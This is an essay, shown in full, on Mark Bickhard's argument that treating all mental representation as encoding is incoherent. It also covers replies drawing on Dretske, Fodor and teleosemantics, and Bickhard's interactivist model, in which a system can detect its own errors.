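# Mark Bickhard's incoherence argument against encodingism

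## What is encodingism?

Encodingism is the assumption that all mental representation is fundamentally encoding. An encoding is an element that carries content by standing in for something else, as three dots stand in for the letter "S" in Morse code. Mark Bickhard, a theoretical psychologist and philosopher at Lehigh University, has argued for more than forty years that this assumption is incoherent. On his account, an encoding can only pass on content that is already available from somewhere else, so a theory that builds every representation out of encodings presupposes the content it is meant to explain.

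In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Bickhard traces the encodingist assumption back at least to Aristotle and finds it in symbolic artificial intelligence, neural network research and standard accounts of the senses. He adds that most theorists hold it implicitly, so a critic can accept his argument and still deny that it applies to their own theory.

### Representation and content

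A representation is a state of a system that is about something and can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. For example, the belief that a dog is in the garden is about the dog, and it is false if the garden is empty. The temperature of a stone heated by the sun depends on the sun, but it is not a representation because it cannot be inaccurate about the sun.

Representational content is whatever makes a representation about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all. Bickhard asks what makes a state of a brain or a computer represent a dog, rather than something else or nothing. Someone who asks only why the state represents a dog and not a wolf assumes that it represents something, which Bickhard also wants explained. He complains that much of the literature tries to pick the right object from a list of candidates, which would help only if the state already represented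 all of them.

Content in this sense comes before truth, because a representation must be supposed to represent something before anyone can ask whether it is correct. Bickhard allows, though, that it may be impossible to solve the problem of content without also solving the problem of truth, and vice versa. He also wants a naturalistic answer, one that explains content with the ordinary resources of science and without presupposing it. In his view, dualism, which treats the mind as a separate kind of thing, has never produced a satisfactory answer either.

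### Encodings as stand-ins

Bickhard takes Morse code as the model of a genuine encoding. Three dots stand in for "S" and three dashes for "O". The substitution is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots and dashes but not letters. Bit patterns are useful in a similar way, because a computer can manipulate them far faster than ink on paper would allow. Such an encoding changes the form and medium of a representation but not its content.

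A pattern of dots and dashes in Morse code gets its content from the letter it stands for. Someone who has never seen the code table hears only clicks. According to Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, users of a code must already represent the patterns of dots and dashes, the characters, and the relation that pairs them, and without that knowledge the clicks do not encode anything.

Definitions of this kind can be stacked, with "X" defined in terms of "Y" and "Y" in terms of "Z". A telegraph clerk might write the number 7 for three dots, and a computer might store the 7 as a string of bits. The bits stand for the 7, the 7 for the dots, and the dots for the letter "S", so the bits have content only because the letter does. The stack can have any finite number of layers, but it cannot go down forever, because then no layer would have any content. The bottom layer must have content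 that does not come from another layer, and encodingism is the claim that this layer also consists of encodings. Bickhard's main argument is that such foundational encodings are impossible.

Map symbols also borrow their content, though this is harder to see. Bickhard points out in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* (1991) that a map symbol represents something for a reader only if the reader knows that it represents something and what it represents. The symbol stands in for a thought in the reader's head, whereas Morse code stands in for letters that anyone can write down.

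Bickhard says repeatedly that encodings exist and are useful, and for some purposes even essential. He denies only that they can be the foundation of representation. He thinks there must be a more basic kind of representation, from which encodings can get their content. In his theory of this basic kind, which he calls interactivism, representation arises from a system's indications of which interactions with its surroundings are possible.

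### Encodings as correspondences

A neuroscientist who says that a cell encodes the brightness of a light means that the cell's activity varies with the brightness, not that somebody drew up a code table. This is a correspondence, a factual relation such as causation or covariation between an internal state and something outside. Many theories of mind use "encoding" in this sense. Bickhard regards it as the most tempting route to encodingism, because a natural correspondence seems to belong to the system itself and not to depend on anyone's convention.

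In Bickhard's example, a researcher finds that certain patterns of activity in a frog's retina or brain occur with certain patterns of light, and that the frog then flicks its tongue and eats a fly. The researcher can see both the nerve activity and the light, and can use one as a sign of the other. The frog has only the nerve activity and no access to the correspondence, and the finding doesn't show that the frog knows anything about patterns of light. Bickhard calls this kind of content observer semantics, meaning content that exists only for someone who sees both the internal state and what it corresponds to.

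The 2009 paper makes the same point with a case from physics. A detector in a mine counts neutrinos, and the count depends by natural law on fusion in the sun. Physicists can treat the count as an encoding of the fusion because they already know about the count, the fusion and the law that connects them. No one could tell from the number alone that it corresponds to anything, let alone to the sun. Bickhard says the same of activity in the optic nerve. A defender of correspondence theories will object that an animal uses its optic nerve to guide its behaviour, while the mine does not use the neutrino count. Bickhard accepts that such use matters, and his own theory starts from it. But he thinks this use explains how the animal survives and does not give the animal any content about light.

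Bickhard finds an unjustified step from correspondence to content in a well-known 1981 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued that a visual system must pick up information from the light, in the sense that its states must covary with the light. Bickhard accepts this. But they then concluded that the system must "transduce" *that the light is so-and-so*. Strictly, transduction is a change of one form of energy into another, which the retina does perform. However closely a state covaries with the light, it doesn't follow that the state has the content that the light is so-and-so. Bickhard remarks that every regularity in nature supplies an unlimited number of correspondences, most of which nobody would call representations.

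Bickhard nevertheless treats the two uses of "encoding" as one. For him, a correspondence serves as an encoding only when somebody knows what it corresponds to. The internal state then stands in for that person's knowledge, just as the dots stand in for the letter. He treats talk of genes "encoding" proteins separately, as a metaphor for the way one process controls another, which does not involve representation.

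### Empty symbols and symbol grounding

Other writers had already noticed that computational theories of mind did not explain how symbols get their meaning. A computer manipulates symbols by their shape. A programmer may intend the string "DOG" to mean dogs, but the program would run the same way if the string meant nothing. The philosopher Ned Block and others wrote of an "empty symbol problem", and in 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave it the name still used today, the symbol grounding problem. The problem is to explain how the symbols in a machine can mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who design or use it.

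Bickhard thinks Harnad's criticism of symbols resembles his own but stops too early. Harnad seemed to assume that only symbols had the problem, and tried to solve it with analog correspondences, in which an internal state varies with something outside the system. Bickhard answers that switching from digital to analog makes no difference, because a correspondence gives the system no content unless the system knows what the correspondence is with, and if it knows that, it already had the content.

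The answer is quick and assumes that a correspondence can give a system content only if the system knows about the correspondence. A supporter of Harnad could say that grounding is meant to explain how such knowledge arises, so it is unfair to demand it in advance. For Bickhard, the explanation would then have to come from something other than the correspondence, which is what he already argues about encodings.

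### Bickhard and his texts

According to his *Vita* (2016), Bickhard earned a first degree in mathematics and a doctorate in human development (1973), both from the University of Chicago, and spent eighteen years in educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin. He moved to Lehigh in 1990 as Henry R. Luce Professor in Cognitive Robotics and the Philosophy of Knowledge.

In 1980 Bickhard published a book, *Cognition, Convention, and Communication*, and a monograph with the same title as his dissertation, *A Model of Developmental and Psychological Processes*. By his own later account, the model was at first narrow and mainly cognitive, and soon proved incompatible with existing theories of language. He chose to extend it into the neighbouring field rather than abandon it, then faced the same choice in one field after another, which is why his criticism of encodings is now part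 of a very large system. In a 1983 book with D. M. Richie, he extended the model to perception through a study of the psychologist James Gibson and replied in detail to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Bickhard states the argument most compactly in the 1991 article, which runs to eight pages in the newsletter *CogSci News*. He sets it out in full in the much longer 1993 paper, where he defines encodings, derives the contradiction, and argues that sensory transduction and trained networks are variants of the same mistake. He also connects the argument with older philosophical problems such as scepticism, the doubt whether anyone can check their representations against the world.

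Bickhard and Terveen (1995), in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, applied the criticism at book length to the AI research of the time. (Some later works give the paperback's date, 1996.) The 2009 paper, part of a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese* on Bickhard's model, opens with a metaphysical argument he had already made in 1993. Bickhard argues that Western philosophy has mostly pictured the world as made of unchanging substances or particles, which would prevent anything really new, including representation, from emerging. He proposes to start from processes instead, and in 2009 he defends this proposal against two arguments that seem to rule out such emergence. David Hume, as usually read, argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that all causal power lies at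 the lowest level of physical entities.

Ten years later, the argument entered a debate in neuroscience. The neuroscientist Romain Brette had questioned the idea of a neural code in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2019), and the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited responses. In *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, Mirski and Bickhard (2019) agreed with Brette but argued that encodingism damages any model of cognition that adopts it, not just models in neuroscience. An encoding, they wrote, always needs an interpreter who already represents both ends of the relation and the relation itself. That knowledge is what a theory of mind should explain. If the theory puts the interpreter inside the head, it must then explain the interpreter's own knowledge, which leads to an "infinite regress of interpretive homunculi".

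In *Neural coding*, his reply to the commentators, Brette (2019) quoted this passage and adopted the word. He used it against two other commentators, Lehky and Sereno, who had suggested that activity across a large population of neurons, and the relations between such patterns, might succeed where a single cell fails. Brette answered that a population has the same problem as a cell, because the observer is still the one who notices the relations. He also challenged defenders of neural codes with the case of heart cells, which fire faster when an animal runs. His critics did not want to say that these cells encode running speed, but defining a code as a mapping from events to neural activity does not explain why they don't. Harnad, another commentator, thought it harmless to call activity along the sensory pathways a neural code. Bickhard's distinction allows this, as long as "code" means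 a correspondence and nobody draws conclusions about content from it.

The position is also easily misunderstood. Several commentators in the exchange thought Brette opposed mental representation in general. He replied that they had equated representation with encoding, and so took any rejection of encoding as a rejection of representation.

The most recent and most comprehensive text is Bickhard's *The Whole Person* (2025), a book of nearly 500 pages that runs from biology to ethics. In his summary of the book, Bickhard names encoding as one of two central mistakes in Western thought since the ancient Greeks; the other is the metaphysics of substances and particles. Lundh (2025), in *Book review*, quotes the passage in which Bickhard restates the argument using the distinction between internal and external relations, which he had written about in 2003. In Morse code, three dots have an external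 relation to "S", because they would be the same three dots if they stood for "T". If a representation is related to its content only externally, someone has to attach the content. A telegraph operator can do this for Morse code, but the need for such a person is a serious problem for a theory of mind. According to Bickhard, the regress stops only if some representations have their content because of what they are. Lundh, a psychologist at Lund University, finds the case against encodingism persuasive but sees a limitation in how little the book says about sentience.

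## Does the argument show that encodings cannot be the foundation?

Bickhard's main argument is a proof by contradiction. He assumes that the lowest level of representation consists of encodings, then argues that they would have no content and so would not be encodings. The proof works if an encoding can get its content only from another representation. That is true of Morse code, but philosophers dispute whether it is true of states in a brain.

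### The proof

In the 1993 paper, Bickhard gives the proof in a few paragraphs. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

1. An encoding has content only because it stands in for a representation that already has that content.
2. One encoding can stand in for another, and that one for a third, but the chain must end. There is therefore a lowest level.
3. If encodingism is true, the elements of the lowest level are also encodings.
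4. Let X be one of these elements. X cannot borrow its content from another representation, because then it would not be at the lowest level.
5. The only remaining source is X itself, so all anyone can say is that X represents whatever X represents.
6. This gives X no content.
7. An encoding must have content, so X is not an encoding, which contradicts step 3.

Encodingists who deny that the chain of encodings ends face a regress, because each encoding depends on the next for its content and none ever has any. If they accept that the chain ends, the lowest encoding has to supply its own content, which is circular. A dictionary that defined a word as "whatever this word means" would have the same fault, because the definition would be true but useless to anyone who did not already know the word.

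Bickhard argues that a programmer cannot avoid the circle by declaring that a string of symbols represents dogs, meaning the animals and not the word, because the programmer still has to use the word "dogs", or some other representation of dogs, to say what the string represents. The string then gets its content from that other representation.

The proof does not cover the possibility that the lowest elements get their content jointly, from their relations to one another. Mathematicians do something like this when they use axioms to fix what "point" and "line" mean. Bickhard relied on such implicit definitions in his 2009 reply to Hume. But implicit definitions probably don't rescue encodingism. Elements defined this way would not stand in for anything, so they would not be encodings in the sense of step 1. Many different structures can also satisfy the same axioms, so it is unclear how relations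 among symbols could make one of them about dogs.

Step 5 has a more serious gap. X cannot borrow its content from another representation, but it doesn't follow that X must be its own source. The content might come from something that is not a representation, such as a cause. Only step 1 excludes this, so the proof is no stronger than step 1.

### The interpreter

Bickhard's *Is Cognition an Autonomous Subsystem?* gives another version of the argument, which concerns the reader of a representation and does not mention levels. It starts with representations outside the head, such as statues and blueprints. Someone has to recognise a statue as a statue and notice whom it resembles. A theory of statues can take the viewer's mind for granted, but a theory of mind has to explain the viewer's own representations. If these also need a reader, the result is the regress of inner interpreters that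 Mirski and Bickhard later described.

In *Whither Representation?*, Bickhard (1998) applies the point to smoke as a sign of fire. But he grants that people learn new facts from encodings, which is why they build telegraphs and neutrino detectors. For example, a family can learn from a telegram that a ship has sunk, but only if they already know what ships and sinking are.

In the 2009 paper, Bickhard's example of the kind of internal relation that would stop the regress is the relation between an arc of a circle and the circle's centre. The arc could not be that arc without this relation, so nobody has to add it afterwards.

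The interpreter version applies only to states that someone has to read. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the furnace, and nothing in the thermostat reads the strip. Defenders of correspondence theories can say the same of brain states, which affect other parts of the brain without anyone interpreting them. Bickhard can reply that the strip's bending turns off the furnace, and that its correspondence with the temperature adds nothing to this effect.

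### Can content come from facts that are not representations?

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the world contained information before it contained minds. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he complains that cognitive scientists often treat information as something that minds assign to meaningless events. He thinks this "assumes what is to be explained", because a theory of mind should explain what the ability to interpret consists in. Bickhard makes much the same charge of circularity against encodingism.

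Dretske defines information by conditional probability. Let *r* be a signal, and let *k* be whatever the receiver already knows about the source. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* exactly when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

A fuel gauge, for instance, carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the reading makes this certain and it was not certain before. Nobody has to look at the gauge. Dretske's definition mentions a receiver's knowledge, but he says that applying the definition repeatedly removes this reference, and that information would still flow without conscious agents.

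He requires a probability of 1 partly so that information is preserved when it is copied. If 0.9 were enough, two links with a probability of 0.91 each would both pass the information on, but the probability from end to end could fall to about 0.83, and the information would then be lost.

The probabilities must also rest on laws of nature. Two telephones that always ring together by coincidence carry no information about each other. In Dretske's example, all the spheres in a certain setting happen to be plastic. A brain state can carry the information that one of them is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, because the laws link the brain state only to the object's shape. Dretske regards this as a modest form of aboutness that needs no interpreter.

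Information in this sense is always true, but a belief can be false. To explain this, Dretske argues that during learning, a brain structure acquires the role of carrying a certain kind of information. Its content is that kind of information, rather than whatever information it carries at a given moment, so a belief is false when the structure later fails in this role.

Other philosophers defend teleosemantics, which holds that content depends at least partly on biological functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use a representation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). On the usual account, a kidney has the function of filtering blood because natural selection favoured earlier kidneys that did so. Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics, distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*,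 applies this distinction to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys that hear a call are its consumers, and their behaviour determines when the call is true. If they respond by climbing trees, which protects them from leopards, the call means that a leopard is near.

On these theories, laws of nature and a history of learning or selection fix the content of basic states, so those states don't borrow it from other representations. If any such theory is right, step 1 is false of brain states, and Bickhard cannot use step 1 to refute the theory without assuming what he has to prove. He could insist that "encoding" means a state with borrowed content, but then the proof would not apply to Dretske's or Millikan's theories. Interactivism also derives content from facts that are not representations, so he cannot object to that in principle and has to show that correspondence and history are the wrong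 facts to derive it from.

### Too many correspondences

Bickhard's next argument starts from the fact that correspondences are common. Suppose a person looks at a table and a certain pattern of brain activity occurs. In the 2009 paper, Bickhard points out that this activity is causally related to the table, to activity in the retina, to the light in front of the eyes and to quantum events in the table's surface. It is also related to the table as it was yesterday, to the making of the table, and to the supernova that produced its materials. He asks which of these relations makes the activity represent the table.

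Dretske accepts that a signal carries many pieces of information. A signal that something is square is also a signal that it is rectangular, and the sound of a doorbell can carry the information that someone is pressing the button. But he does not think a statement means everything it carries information about. A man who says he won't come to a party may reveal that he dislikes the host, but that is not what his words mean. Dretske's theory of learning is supposed to select the right piece of information.

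The 1993 paper considers two ways to narrow the choice of correspondence. One is to look at what the system does next. A frog's tongue-flick is useful when there is a fly but not when there is only a fly-like pattern of light, so the correspondence with the fly seems to be the relevant one. The other is to ask which correspondence explains why natural selection favoured the behaviour. Bickhard replies that an observer may be able to use either method to tell which correspondence matters, but the frog still has no access to the fly's end of the relation. He makes the same objection to choosing from a list of candidates.

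This reply is weaker against teleosemantics. Papineau says that the monkeys' behaviour gives the call its meaning, rather than selecting one from several it already has. Bickhard needs a further reason to deny that behaviour can give a call meaning, especially since his own theory also begins with what an animal can do.

His charge that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly inferred content from covariation is more successful. He adds that their reasoning was circular, because they concluded that the visual system must encode the light by assuming that it could not pick up information in any other way. But any process whose results covary with the light picks up information in their sense, whether or not it represents anything. Dretske's theory avoids this mistake because it requires a history of learning for information to become belief.

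### Must a system know what its states correspond to?

In his answer to Harnad, Bickhard assumed that a system must know what its states correspond to. If this requirement is taken literally, no theory of basic representation could meet it, including Bickhard's own, because knowing what a state corresponds to is already a case of representing. In the 1998 paper, Bickhard says that the content of a basic representation is implicit. If an animal's internal state indicates that an action will have a certain outcome, it implies that the surroundings have whatever properties are needed for that outcome, but the animal doesn't have to know what those properties are.

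It is more reasonable to ask that content make a difference to the system. In 2009, Bickhard applied this test to a theory Dretske published in 1988. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when a light is on, because food is then available. The light produces a state C in the rat's brain, and C comes to cause the pressing. As the philosopher Stephen Stich explains the theory, this happens because C indicates that food is available. Indicating this then becomes C's function, and C represents that food is available.

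Bickhard objects that this "because" cannot describe a cause. The rat has no access to the correlation between C and the food, so the correlation can have no effects inside the rat. He also reads Dretske as making representation part of the best explanation of behaviour. On that reading, someone would have to give the explanation, and that person's own representations would then need explaining.

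The first objection seems too strong. If the light had not gone together with food, pressing the lever would not have brought a reward, and the link in the rat's brain would not have formed. The correlation therefore helped to shape the brain, although the rat never noticed it. It is harder to say what the correlation contributes once the link exists. Bickhard presses this point with a thought experiment from Millikan. A lion comes into existence by accident and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in the zoo. If content depends on history, the new lion's states have no content, yet it will behave exactly like the other lion. Content of this kind seems to make no difference to what an animal does now.

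A defender of teleosemantics can accept this result and say that history still explains why the zoo lion has a brain that works so well. Many people will find that unsatisfying, because they think an animal's beliefs help cause its behavior. Their objection would be a reason to prefer another theory, but it would not show that teleosemantics is incoherent, which is what Bickhard set out to prove.

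Some critics of Dretske draw a milder conclusion. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

The dispute may also be only about words. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that the states described by Dretske and Millikan are genuine representations. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a reply to them, dismisses the disagreement as verbal and suggests calling the states "schmepresentations". To avoid the same reply, Bickhard has to name something that genuine representation does for an animal and that these states cannot.

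### Copying, emergence and innate concepts

Bickhard supports the proof with three related arguments. The first, taken from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, is that if our representations were copies of the world, we would have to know the world already to make them. This is a good argument against the view that the mind deliberately constructs a likeness of things. It is less effective against a causal theory, since a camera can produce a picture without knowing what is in front of it. Bickhard would answer that the picture represents something only to a viewer, but that reply returns to the interpreter argument.

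The second argument starts from the emergence of representation. There were no representations at the time of the Big Bang, and there are some now, so representation must have arisen at least once from things that did not represent. Bickhard's 1993 paper compares basic encodings to atoms, which are not made of other atoms. An encodingist can explain complex representations as combinations of simpler ones, but cannot explain the simplest ones this way. A theory that makes the emergence of representation impossible must therefore be false.

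Few philosophers would deny that representation emerged. Dretske does not deny it, and he calls information the raw material from which minds were made. The argument works against a theory that only recombines existing contents. Whether Dretske's theory does only that depends again on step 1.

The third argument starts from Fodor's case for innate concepts. Fodor assumed that people learn a concept by forming a hypothesis about what falls under it and testing the hypothesis. To form the hypothesis, they must already have the concept or be able to build it from others. Basic concepts can't be built from others, so nobody can learn them this way, and Fodor concluded that they are all innate. Bickhard replies that if content must always come from earlier content, evolution could not have produced it either, so calling the concepts innate only moves the problem to an earlier time.

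Fodor could answer that evolution does not test hypotheses. A mutation can produce a brain that responds to dogs without anyone having thought about dogs beforehand. This answer does not defeat the version of Bickhard's reply in the 2009 paper. If evolution could produce new content by some natural process, Bickhard argues, Fodor has to show that a brain cannot do so during learning, and he has not shown it. In a discussion published in 1980, Fodor himself said he was inclined to think that "the argument has to be wrong" and that there must be a very different kind of learning. Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, treat Fodor's conclusion as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions behind it.

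### Wu's representation regress

Yiling Wu's *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis without mentioning Bickhard. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations that it can use in reasoning and that can be wrong. Wu argues that theorists who try to explain this rely at some step on concepts that apply only to systems that already represent. If they use the same concepts to explain that prior capacity to represent, the problem recurs. Wu calls this the Representation Regress.

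Wu finds the pattern in five traditions, including teleosemantics and Fodor's theory of an inner language of thought. Unlike Bickhard, Wu does not call these theories incoherent. In Wu's view, they may be right about what fixes the content of existing representations, and the regress arises only when someone uses them to explain the first representations. Wu also allows that a new theory might avoid the regress.

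Wu's criticism of teleosemantics also differs from Bickhard's. Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose representation, but objects that the systems that use a signal must already be using it as a representation. A follower of Millikan could deny this, because one can describe monkeys running up a tree after a noise without saying that the noise means anything to them. Wu therefore provides little independent support for step 1.

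Enactivism, another of the five, explains cognition through an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Its radical form holds that basic cognition involves no representations. Wu does not dispute this, but argues that if reasoning about absent or abstract things requires content, enactivists must explain how content later arose. Wu notes that Hutto and Myin themselves call this "the hard problem of content".

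Wu asks of theories that explain representation by physical mechanisms why particular states count as representations, and not just as states with certain causes and effects. Wu does not discuss interactivism, but the same question would apply to it, since it is supposed to start from processes that do not represent. Bickhard answers that an indication of what an action will lead to can be false, and that the system can sometimes discover this by acting. Wu similarly requires that a failure to represent correctly register in the system's own organisation, and not only in an observer's judgement.

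## Why must a system be able to detect its own errors?

For Bickhard, a genuine representation is one whose errors the animal itself can discover. Most theories of content are meant to explain only how a representation can be wrong at all, and even that is hard to explain with a correspondence theory.

### How can a correspondence be wrong?

Suppose that a state in someone's brain represents whatever it corresponds to. Cows set it off, so it seems to mean "cow". On a dark night a horse sets it off too, and most people would say that the person has mistaken the horse for a cow. But the state then corresponds to horses on dark nights as well as to cows. By the rule we supposed, it means "cow or horse on a dark night", so it represented the horse correctly. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

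In *Interactivism*, Bickhard argues more generally that the theory cannot account for false representations. According to the theory, a representation exists only if the right correspondence holds, and if that correspondence holds, the representation is correct.

Fodor tried to solve the problem with his criterion of asymmetric dependence. A horse sets off the state only when someone takes it for a cow, so horses would not set it off if cows did not. Cows would still set it off even if horses never did. Because the horse cases depend on the cow cases but not the other way round, the state means "cow".

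In the 1993 paper, Bickhard agrees that there must be some asymmetry between correct representation and error, but he offers a counterexample to Fodor's account from cell biology. A control molecule fits into a receptor on the surface of a cell and starts a process inside. A poison molecule that partly mimics it fits the same receptor and starts the same process. The poison could not do this if the control molecule could not, but the control molecule would still work without the poison. This is the asymmetry Fodor describes, yet the cell doesn't represent either molecule, so the poison causes a malfunction, not a representational error.

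The example shows that asymmetric dependence is not enough for content. Fodor could restrict the criterion to states that are already symbols in a mind, and Bickhard allows that the criterion might then identify errors correctly. But Fodor would still have to explain what makes those states symbols.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog will snap at a small pellet that moves like a fly. Teleosemantics can explain why this is a mistake, for example on the grounds that the frog's state evolved because it led earlier frogs to flies. That explains how the frog can be wrong, but it doesn't follow that the frog can detect its error.

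Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, quote a remark by Fodor that compares the frog with Macbeth, who is startled by a dagger that is not there. Fodor says that he and Macbeth both make mistakes but are "both in a position to recover", whereas frogs cannot tell flies from pellets. Fodor did not develop the idea much, but Bickhard made it a test for every naturalistic theory of representation.

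In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard argues that a system must be able to detect errors in its own representations and change what it does as a result, without an outside observer. He calls this test system-detectable error, and argues that Fodor's theory and teleosemantics both fail it. Suppose a frog mistakes a pellet for a fly. To discover its mistake, the frog would have to know what its state is supposed to represent. That depends on evolutionary history according to teleosemantics, and on what would happen if flies had no effect on frogs according to Fodor. The frog has no access to either. Even if it did, it would have to compare this content with the thing in front of it. It would need a correct representation of the pellet to do that, which is the original problem.

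This argument assumes that detecting an error means comparing a content with the world. But a frog might detect its error by spitting the pellet out. A follower of Millikan could say that the bad taste reveals the error, although the frog knows nothing about its ancestors. Bickhard cannot object to this mechanism, because his own model relies on much the same kind of feedback. He can point out that on the Millikan view an error is defined by history but detected by taste, so the frog would register a nourishing fly with a bad taste as a mistake even though, by the historical standard, it is not one. In Bickhard's model, the system detects the failure of exactly what its state indicated.

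### Learning and the sceptic

Bickhard holds that a system must be able to detect its own errors mainly because animals and people learn from their mistakes. A system that cannot detect an error cannot use it to correct an action or to learn. He argues that anything that looks like learning in such a system must have been built into it. Since error-guided behaviour and learning plainly occur, a theory that rules them out is false.

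This shows that a theory must leave room for detectable error, at least in animals that learn. It does not show that a state must be checkable to be a representation. For that, Bickhard relies on a more disputable principle, that a state can be true for a system only if it can also be false for that system. Otherwise, he says, it represents something only for an observer. Supporters of teleosemantics will probably reject this principle, because they hold that the frog's state is false whether or not the frog can ever tell.

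His other reason concerns scepticism. The sceptic argues that to check a representation, people would have to compare it with the thing it represents, but they can reach the thing only through representations. Testing a consequence instead, for example by walking up to the cow and touching it, does not help if touch also delivers encodings, because people are still checking encodings against encodings. Some philosophers concluded that there was no need to suppose a world beyond the representations, a view known as idealism.

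Bickhard argues that because learning from error does happen, the sceptic's argument must have a false premise. He thinks it is the assumption that all representation is encoding. When an action fails, the failure is an event within the system, and nobody has to interpret it first.

This only partly answers scepticism. An animal can learn from a failed action that something was wrong, but not what the world is really like. Bickhard accepts that the reasons for an error are "at best defeasibly discoverable", meaning that later evidence can overturn any conclusion about them. The sceptic can also imagine a perfect illusion, in which every action turns out as expected. Bickhard's account seems to imply that the victim's basic representations would then be true, since they concern only how interactions will go, and many sceptics would take that as a concession.

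### How the interactive model works

The 1993 paper describes a very small system that is supposed to pass the test. One part is a differentiator, a process that interacts with its surroundings and ends in one of two internal states, A or B. It thereby sorts environments into two classes according to the state they leave it in. It doesn't describe those environments, because nothing in state A specifies what A-type environments have in common. Concluding that A encodes "fly" because those environments all contain flies would be observer semantics again.

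The system also has a goal and two strategies, which Bickhard labels S120 and S137. If the goal were a representation of a desired result, the explanation would be circular, so he makes it a switch, like the one in a thermostat. The switch ends the activity when a certain internal condition holds and otherwise starts a strategy. State A makes S120 available to the switch, and state B makes S137 available. Bickhard calls making a strategy available in this way a functional indication. The system doesn't have to use the strategy indicated. For example, a frog with a fly in view may still jump into the water if the shadow of a hawk passes over.

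The system expects each strategy to end in certain internal states. The 1999 paper *Interaction and Representation* explains that these states must be internal because the system would have to represent an external result to expect it, but it can enter or fail to enter an internal state without representing anything. Bickhard compares indications to pointers in a computer program, which can pick out a subroutine without describing what it does.

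When A indicates S120, the indication is in effect a claim that S120 will work in the system's current surroundings. If the system starts S120 and S120 reaches none of its expected end states, perhaps because it gets stuck in a loop, the claim was false. The failure is already a condition inside the system, so it can trigger something else, such as a learning process that tries new arrangements and keeps the ones that succeed.

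Bickhard distinguishes a false indication from what he calls instrumental error, in which S120 reaches one of its expected end states but the goal is not met. The indication was true, and the mistake was to use S120 for that goal. In the frog's case, S120 might be flicking the tongue and swallowing. If the tongue meets only air, the indication was false. If the frog swallows a pellet and stays hungry, the strategy ran as expected and the error is instrumental. But if the expected end state includes the taste of food, the pellet makes the indication false. So whether the frog misrepresents anything depends on details of its nervous system that the example does not specify.

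The word "failure" also needs a standard, since a strategy that stops in an unexpected state is, physically, just another event. Bickhard derives this standard from the way some processes keep themselves going. A flame produces the heat it needs to burn and helps to draw in fresh oxygen. A bacterium can also switch between ways of maintaining itself. It keeps swimming while it moves up a sugar gradient and tumbles when it moves down. In Bickhard's view, whatever helps such a process survive serves a function, and indications do so by helping it choose what to do. Function in this sense does not depend on ancestry, so the heart of Millikan's accidental lion has a function as soon as it starts beating.

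These indications are much simpler than thoughts about objects such as cows. Bickhard proposes that they join up into large webs, in which one interaction makes others possible. A child can look at a toy block from different sides, drop it or chew it. Each of these interactions leads to the others, and the whole pattern survives when the child leaves the room or puts the block in a box, though not when someone burns it. For the child, the block is this stable pattern. The idea comes largely from Piaget. For numbers, Bickhard adds a second system that interacts with the first. If the first system repeats an action three times, "three" is a property of its activity, which the second system can represent. He offers these only as sketches, to show that objects and abstractions are not obviously beyond the model.

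### Is the test too easy or too strict?

Bickhard accepts, and even welcomes, the consequence that a system with only one switch and two strategies can represent something. He argues that evolution could hardly have produced representation if it existed only in complicated systems, whereas a single-celled organism could have a control structure of this kind. He admits that an error has few consequences in the minimal system and matters much more once a learning process depends on it. But he doesn't think every control device can represent. In the Singularity Weblog interview *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, he said that computers could never have the necessary standard of correctness, because it arises only in systems that, like a flame, depend on constant exchange with their surroundings.

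People never check most of what they believe, but Bickhard's test requires only that error be "at least potentially detectable". A frog that never meets a certain kind of fly is still organised so that it would flick its tongue if it did, and the attempt could fail. The test is harder to apply to a belief about the distant past that no action could now show to be false. If "potentially" covers what someone could have found out by being there, the test excludes very little, and a supporter of teleosemantics could claim that their theory passes too. If it covers only what the system can find out as it is, some ordinary beliefs may not count as representations. They might still qualify through their links to beliefs that people can test, but that answer relies on the webs that Bickhard only sketches.

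Another difficulty is that an action may depend on many conditions. When it fails, as Bickhard himself says, the system learns only that at least one of them was missing. Trial and selection can still make progress, because it can discard an arrangement that fails without knowing why it failed. This is a reasonable account of how simple learning could start, but it does not explain how a person works out that the animal in the field was a horse, which takes much more knowledge.

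The content of an indication may also seem too thin. On Bickhard's account, the frog represents only the possibility of flicking its tongue and eating, not the fly. The indication therefore doesn't distinguish between environments that support the same interaction. Bickhard counts this as a strength, since an animal needs to distinguish environments only as finely as its actions require. That is plausible for frogs, but people can think about one particular cow, or about cows as opposed to perfect imitations of cows. The model's explanation of these thoughts again depends on the unfinished account of objects.

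### Is guiding action enough?

Gładziejewski (2015) raises a more basic objection in *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too*. He agrees that representations guide action but denies that guiding action makes something a representation. He follows the philosopher William Ramsey, who holds that anyone who calls a state a representation must show that it functions as a representation and not merely as a cause. For example, the function of a gun's firing pin is to respond reliably to the trigger, but the pin does not represent that someone has pulled the trigger.

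Gładziejewski argues that, by this standard, calling Bickhard's indications representations adds nothing to an explanation. A biologist can say that an internal state prepares an action and that the action succeeds only under certain conditions, without adding that the state represents those conditions.

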